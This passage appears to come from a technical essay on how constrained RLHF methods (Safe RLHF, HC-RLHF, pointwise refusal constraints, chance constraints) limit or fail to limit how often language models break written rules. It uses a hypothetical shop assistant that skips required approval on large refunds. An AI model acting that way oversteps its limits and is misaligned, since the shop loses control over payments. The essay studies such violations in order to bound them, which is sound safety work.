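The stricter version of PPO-LTL had the lowest collision rate of all the methods tested, but also one of the highest collision counts. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates as violations divided by steps, but this definition doesn't fit the table. Plain PPO had 8 collisions and an average episode of 4,030 steps, which gives a ratio of at most 0.2%. Without a clear denominator, a developer cannot convert these rates into V.

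The spreads are also wide enough that chance could explain part of the differences between methods. When Zhang and colleagues removed the collision rule, the collision rate was 15.9%, hardly different from the 14.3% with the rule. The stricter version's average cost was 0.25, far above its limit of 0.02 if both are on the same scale.

The paper's theorem bounds how far the policy and the multiplier are from settling, averaged over training, and doesn't bound V either. For the multiplier, this distance is the size of its next update divided by the step size. The bound has a term that never shrinks, proportional to the largest possible gap between the expected cost and the limit. But the distance can't exceed that gap under any algorithm, so the bound adds very little. Even a distance of zero would not imply compliance, because the theorem caps the multiplier. Once the multiplier reaches the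 cap, it stops moving however far the cost is over the limit.

### Which temporal rules an agent can learn

For some temporal rules, no training method can provide a general learning guarantee. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) ask when a temporal formula is PAC learnable, using a policy's probability of satisfying the formula in place of a model's loss. To be PAC learnable, a formula must need only a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and that number must be enough in every environment of that size. They prove that this is possible exactly when, for some fixed number H, the first H steps of any run determine whether it satisfies the formula.

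Their counterexample is easy to adapt to the shop. Suppose the assistant can forward a request to either of two queues. Each attempt with the right queue has a small probability p of reaching someone who answers, and each attempt with the wrong queue has the same probability of closing the request unanswered. Otherwise nothing happens and the assistant can try again. Always using the right queue gets every request answered eventually, but the assistant can only guess which queue is right until it has seen an answer or a closure.

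The number of attempts it needs is at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

At δ = 5%, this number is about 2,300 when p is 0.1% and 2.3 million when p is one in a million. If p is unknown, no finite number is enough. The rule "never close a request unanswered" has the same problem, even though closing a single request unanswered breaks it.

This result concerns learning near-optimal behaviour over unlimited time in an unknown environment. The shop can still test a finished assistant on runs of a fixed length and block unapproved payments. The answer rule becomes learnable if it has a deadline of 100 steps and the run has a fixed length, because 100 steps after a request are enough to tell whether the assistant answered it in time.

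Discounting is another way to make learning possible. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if a program can compute its value to any desired accuracy from a long enough initial part of the run. Discounted cost meets this condition because late steps add little to it, but for the same reason it barely reflects late violations. The paper also describes many automaton-based reward schemes as proxies for LTL, because they match the original formula only as their settings approach a limit that training can't reach.

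Guarantees for the original formulas are again possible if the developer knows more about the environment. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) assumes a known recurrence time T, a number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run enters a group of states that it never leaves and visits each of them twice. The run's behavior in those T steps then shows how it will behave forever.

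The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities from experience and assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to success, which encourages exploration. It repeatedly computes the best policy for this estimated environment, runs it for T steps and updates the estimates. It stops when it has enough data on every action the policy can reach in that time. With high confidence, the resulting policy's chance of satisfying the rule is within 6ε of the best possible. For example, if the best policy has a V of 0.5% and ε is 0.1%, the resulting policy's V is at most 1.1% with the same confidence.

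Perez and colleagues show how to bound T when it is unknown, using the smallest positive transition probability, but the bound can be enormous. With ten states, a smallest probability of 10% and ε = 5%, the bound is about 740 billion steps.

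## Rule violations in language models

Most rules about a language model's responses contain terms that only people or another model can judge. Researchers who train language models with multipliers therefore usually replace the rule with a score from a learned cost model. Limiting the average score is different from limiting the share of responses that break the written rule.

### The average cost of a response

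*Safe RLHF*, by Dai, Pan and colleagues, brought the multiplier into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Crowdworkers labelled each response as safe or unsafe using a guide with 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harm. The researchers used these data to train two models with 7 billion parameters each: a reward model for helpfulness, R, and a cost model for harm, C, where a positive C means "unsafe".

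A language model of the same size, Alpaca-7B, then learned to maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] at or below a limit c. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The multiplier changed according to

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(mean cost − c),

where α is a step size and the mean cost is a moving average. Plain dual ascent adds to λ, but this rule multiplies it, so λ never reaches zero. With λ = 1, α = 0.01 and a mean cost 2 above the limit, λ rises to 1.02. PPO updated the language model, with an extra charge for moving away from the model that started the round.

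Dai and colleagues describe the limit on the mean score as a way to control the probability of harmful responses, but very low scores can offset the positive scores of harmful responses. Even if no score can fall below −12, a mean of −3 shows only that fewer than 75% of responses are harmful.

The experimental evidence for the method is strong. According to the crowdworkers, the share of harmful responses to the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45% over the three rounds. The multiplier was only part of the cause, because between rounds the team also trained new reward and cost models and collected new prompts that had drawn harmful responses from the model. The team separately compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, none of the fixed weights improved helpfulness and harmlessness together as well as the multiplier did.

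The cost model could not have measured a rate as low as 2.45%. In the last round it classified about 86% of test responses correctly. If 2.45% of responses were unsafe and the model was equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, about 87% of its flags would be false alarms. The crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time.

### A statistical test of the average

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues add a Seldonian test to this approach. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains on one part of the prompts under a stricter constraint than the developer wants,

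mean cost + K × (standard deviation of the cost) ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. K adds four times the usual t-test margin for a training batch to twice the margin for the test set. Dual ascent adjusts the multiplier. A t-test of the mean cost on the remaining prompts then decides whether the method returns the model.

By the theorem, the probability that the method returns a model with a mean cost above τ is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the average test score follows a bell curve and that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Hoeffding's inequality removes the need for the first assumption if the scores are bounded.

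As in Safe RLHF, the limit applies to a mean score, so a model can meet it even if the cost model rates one response in ten as unsafe.

In Chittepu and colleagues' method, the zero point of the cost model's scores is arbitrary. They train the cost model only on comparisons, so its loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged but could make a language model fail the test. Safe RLHF avoids this problem because its safe and unsafe labels determine where zero lies.

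The printed algorithm also compares the cost with zero without first subtracting τ. This makes no difference when τ = 0, but when τ = −12, a model with a mean cost of −1 could pass. A developer should therefore subtract τ before running the test.

Chittepu and colleagues checked the theorem with 30 training runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model at δ = 10%, and none returned a model over the limit. Thirty independent successes would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 9.5% on the failure probability, just below the promised 10%. But the runs used resampled data, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed its safety test, so the experiment did not show the test rejecting a bad model.

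They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Between 97% and 99% of responses from the HC-RLHF models were safe according to the cost model, but training had used the same cost model, so those figures may be too favourable. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and judged HC-RLHF's less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with 25 ties.

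The developer could turn this guarantee into one about frequency by counting the test responses that score above zero and calculating an exact binomial upper limit on their rate. If 40 of 4,000 responses were flagged this way, the flagged rate would be at most 1.3% with 95% confidence. For Rule A, a program could flag the responses, and the result would be a bound on V. For harmful text, the developer would still have to correct for the cost model's mistakes.

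### Calculating the multiplier before training

RLHF usually includes a charge for moving away from a reference model π_ref, and this makes the best multiplier easier to find. For a prompt x and a response y with reward r and cost c, the objective at a given λ is

E[r] − λE[c] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where π is the trained model and β sets the charge. If training could choose any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

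π_λ(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) exp( (r − λc) / β ).

For a fixed multiplier λ, the optimal model is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) uses this kind of result to derive an explicit formula for the dual function, which is convex and depends only on λ. A developer can therefore find the best λ first and then train the language model once, instead of alternating between the two.

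Suppose the reference assistant skips approval on 30% of large refunds, skipping earns 1 extra point of reward, and β = 1. Let the cost be 1 for a skipped approval and 0 otherwise. Limiting skipped approvals to 1% of large refunds takes a multiplier of about 4.75, because the odds of skipping are then

(0.3 / 0.7) × e^(1 − 4.75) ≈ 0.01.

The skipping rate changes smoothly with λ, so it doesn't jump as it does from assistant A to assistant B. But a real network may be unable to reproduce π_λ. Guarantees for its reward and its constraint then hold only up to a gap that depends on how close the network can get to π_λ, and only if training finds good parameters.

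*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) proves bounds on constraint violations for a related method based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The proof does not extend to policies defined by a network's parameters, because the problem can then be non-convex.

In the refund example, the cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so its mean is the violation rate. If the cost were a learned score, even the best multiplier would limit only the mean score.

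### A separate limit for every prompt

*Every Sample Counts*, by Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, constrains the probability of refusal instead of an average cost. The model must refuse every unsafe prompt with at least a set probability. On every safe prompt, the probability of refusing must stay below another limit, so the model cannot meet the first requirement by refusing everything. Training keeps the model close to a helpful but unsafe reference model, subject to these constraints.

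Each training prompt has its own multiplier. The method uses the augmented Lagrangian with a fixed quadratic weight and trains the model for a few steps between multiplier updates. An optional relaxation lets the model exceed the limit on difficult prompts, with a penalty proportional to the square of the excess.

This constraint applies directly to the model's outputs, unlike a limit on a cost score. If a model gives a particular refusal to a prompt with 95% probability, all its other responses to that prompt, including harmful ones, have a total probability of 5%. If this held for every unsafe prompt, V would be at most 5% among those prompts.

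The probability must be that of the whole refusal. In another task, where the model decides whether to call a tool, Hounie and colleagues limit the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). At a typical probability of 0.95 per token, a 20-token response has a probability of only 0.95^20, or about 36%.

Training enforces the limits only on the training prompts. Hounie and colleagues prove that the relaxed training problem has no duality gap under mild conditions, but leave bounds for new prompts to future work.

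The method was tested on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with 12,000 safety examples. The trained model refused 100% of held-out unsafe prompts, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average constraint lowered the win rate by 9%. Refusals were identified by keyword search, so a response that apologised and then gave harmful instructions could have been counted as a refusal.

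On a different set of prompts, a cost model from the Safe RLHF project classified 96% of the pointwise method's responses as harmless, compared with 71% for a fixed penalty and 53% and 78% for two settings of the average constraint. The pointwise method also did better on the worst cases. Among the 5% of test examples with the largest constraint values, the average value was 0.09 for the pointwise method, 0.31 for the average constraint and 0.32 for the penalty. In a third task, ranking search results, tightening the average limit or raising the fixed penalty barely changed the largest violations.

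### Limiting how many examples get worse

Fine-tuning a language model for a new task can undo its safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this with a chance constraint. They use 5,000 prompts, each with a stored safe response. The constraint allows the response's negative log-probability to rise more than 0.1 above its value before fine-tuning (a fall of about 10% in probability) on at most 5% of the prompts.

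The indicator for "Δ is above 0.1" has no useful slope, so training replaces it with

max(0, 1 + 10(Δ − 0.1)),

which is above 1 whenever Δ is above 0.1. The mean of this term must be at most 0.05. With these settings the expression simplifies to max(0, 10Δ), so the requirement is

E[ max(0, Δ) ] ≤ 0.005.

The substitute constraint limits the mean of a clipped violation term to 0.005. By Markov's inequality, this ensures that the violation Δ exceeds 0.1 on at most 5% of examples. The substitute is stricter than the original constraint. For example, if Δ is 0.006 on every example, none is above 0.1, but the clipped mean is over the 0.005 limit.

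The method calculates a new multiplier at every training step. Let L be the fine-tuning loss and g the amount by which the mean of the replacement term exceeds 0.05. The training direction is −∇L − λ∇g, with

λ = max( 0, (κg − ∇g·∇L) / ‖∇g‖² ).

Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the learning rate. The correction is then the smallest one that should bring g to zero or below, based on its current slope. If the ordinary step already does this, λ is zero. In theory, a model that starts within the limit stays there, but this requires exact values of g and its slope. In training, both are estimated from small batches, which Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge can lead to violations. They suggest adding a buffer to the constraint.

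Even with exact values, the constraint would not limit how often the model gives harmful responses. A long stored response has a tiny probability under any model, so preserving that probability leaves almost all other responses unconstrained. The constraint also measures change from the starting model, which may already be unsafe.

The experiments illustrate this second problem. Entesari and Fazlyab gave three models safety training and then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. A classifier checked the responses to 700 held-out harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage it flagged when the other half of the examples came from a task about classifying sentiment:

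| Model | Before safety training | After safety training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After constrained fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.6% | 34.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 91.0% | 77.6% |

With the constraint, fine-tuning barely changed the flagged rate, as intended. But the rates were already high before fine-tuning, and safety training had raised them in two of the three models. On school mathematics, a harder task, the constraint also reduced how much the model learned. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 26.7% accuracy with the constraint, compared with 63.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

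Entesari and Fazlyab propose applying the chance constraint to a reward model's scores for the language model's own responses. This would bring the constraint closer to V but make it depend on the reward model's accuracy.

### What each guarantee limits

| Work | Quantity limited | Theoretical result |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Mean score from a cost model | None |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Mean score from a cost model | Mean within the limit at a stated confidence level |
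| *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* | Mean score | Formula for finding the best multiplier |
| *Every Sample Counts* | Probability of refusing each prompt | No duality gap for the relaxed training problem |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | Share of stored safe responses that become less likely | Model stays within the limit if gradients are exact |

None of these results bounds the rate at which new responses break a written rule. The theorem for a large fixed weight in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* also limits a mean score. *Every Sample Counts* comes closest because it deals with refusals, which are actual outputs, but it gives no bound for new prompts. A developer can still bound V for any of these models by freezing the model and testing it on fresh prompts.

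### Two responses to the same prompt

A language model usually picks each word at random from a distribution, so it can follow a rule once and break it the next time it gets the same prompt. Let v(x) be the probability that a response to prompt x breaks the rule, and let V be the average of v(x) over prompts.

Suppose one assistant always breaks a rule on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, while another breaks it in 1% of its responses to every prompt. Both have a V of 1%. If the shop draws fresh prompts and samples one response to each, the number of violations follows the same binomial distribution for both assistants. The exact limit therefore accounts for the randomness in both the prompts and the responses.

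If a customer sends one random prompt ten times, the chance of at least one violation is still 1% for the assistant that fails on particular prompts, but 9.6% for the other. To account for retries, the shop can sample ten responses to each test prompt and count the prompt as a failure if any response breaks the rule. If all 299 test prompts pass, the shop can be 95% confident that the chance of a violation in ten attempts at a new prompt is at most 1%.

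Those 2,990 responses do not support the 0.1% limit on V that 2,995 independent requests would, because they come from only 299 prompts. An assistant that always fails on 1% of prompts has a 5% chance of passing all 299, however many times the shop repeats each one.

The test also has to use the same sampling settings as the deployed assistant, including the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Suppose the model is choosing between two words, and the one that would violate the rule has a 1% probability at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 the probability falls to 0.01%, and at 1.2 it rises to 2.1%. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, would never produce the violation. Dai and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.2 during training but used greedy decoding when they evaluated their models with learned reward and cost models. That evaluation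 therefore did not measure violations from sampling.

Bounding v(x) for a single prompt requires many sampled responses to it. For example, showing with 95% confidence that v(x) is at most 1% takes 299 responses with no violations. If the rule requires a fixed refusal, the developer can instead calculate the refusal's probability directly from the network's outputs.

### Interpreting a published violation rate

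Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. To turn a percentage in a system card into a bound on V, a reader needs to know the number of prompts. A compliance rate of 99.5% could mean one violation in 200 prompts or 50 violations in 10,000. The 95% upper limit is 2.35% in the first case and 0.63% in the second.

In Entesari and Fazlyab's test, the classifier flagged 245 of the 700 responses from the safety-trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The upper limit on the model's flagged rate is about 38%, but only for harmful prompts like those in the test. The overall flagged rate also depends on how often customers send such prompts, so a developer should report the flagged rate both for harmful prompts and overall.

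For a written rule, the reader also needs its exact wording, the checker's error rates on the final model's responses, the test settings and the number of earlier attempts that failed.
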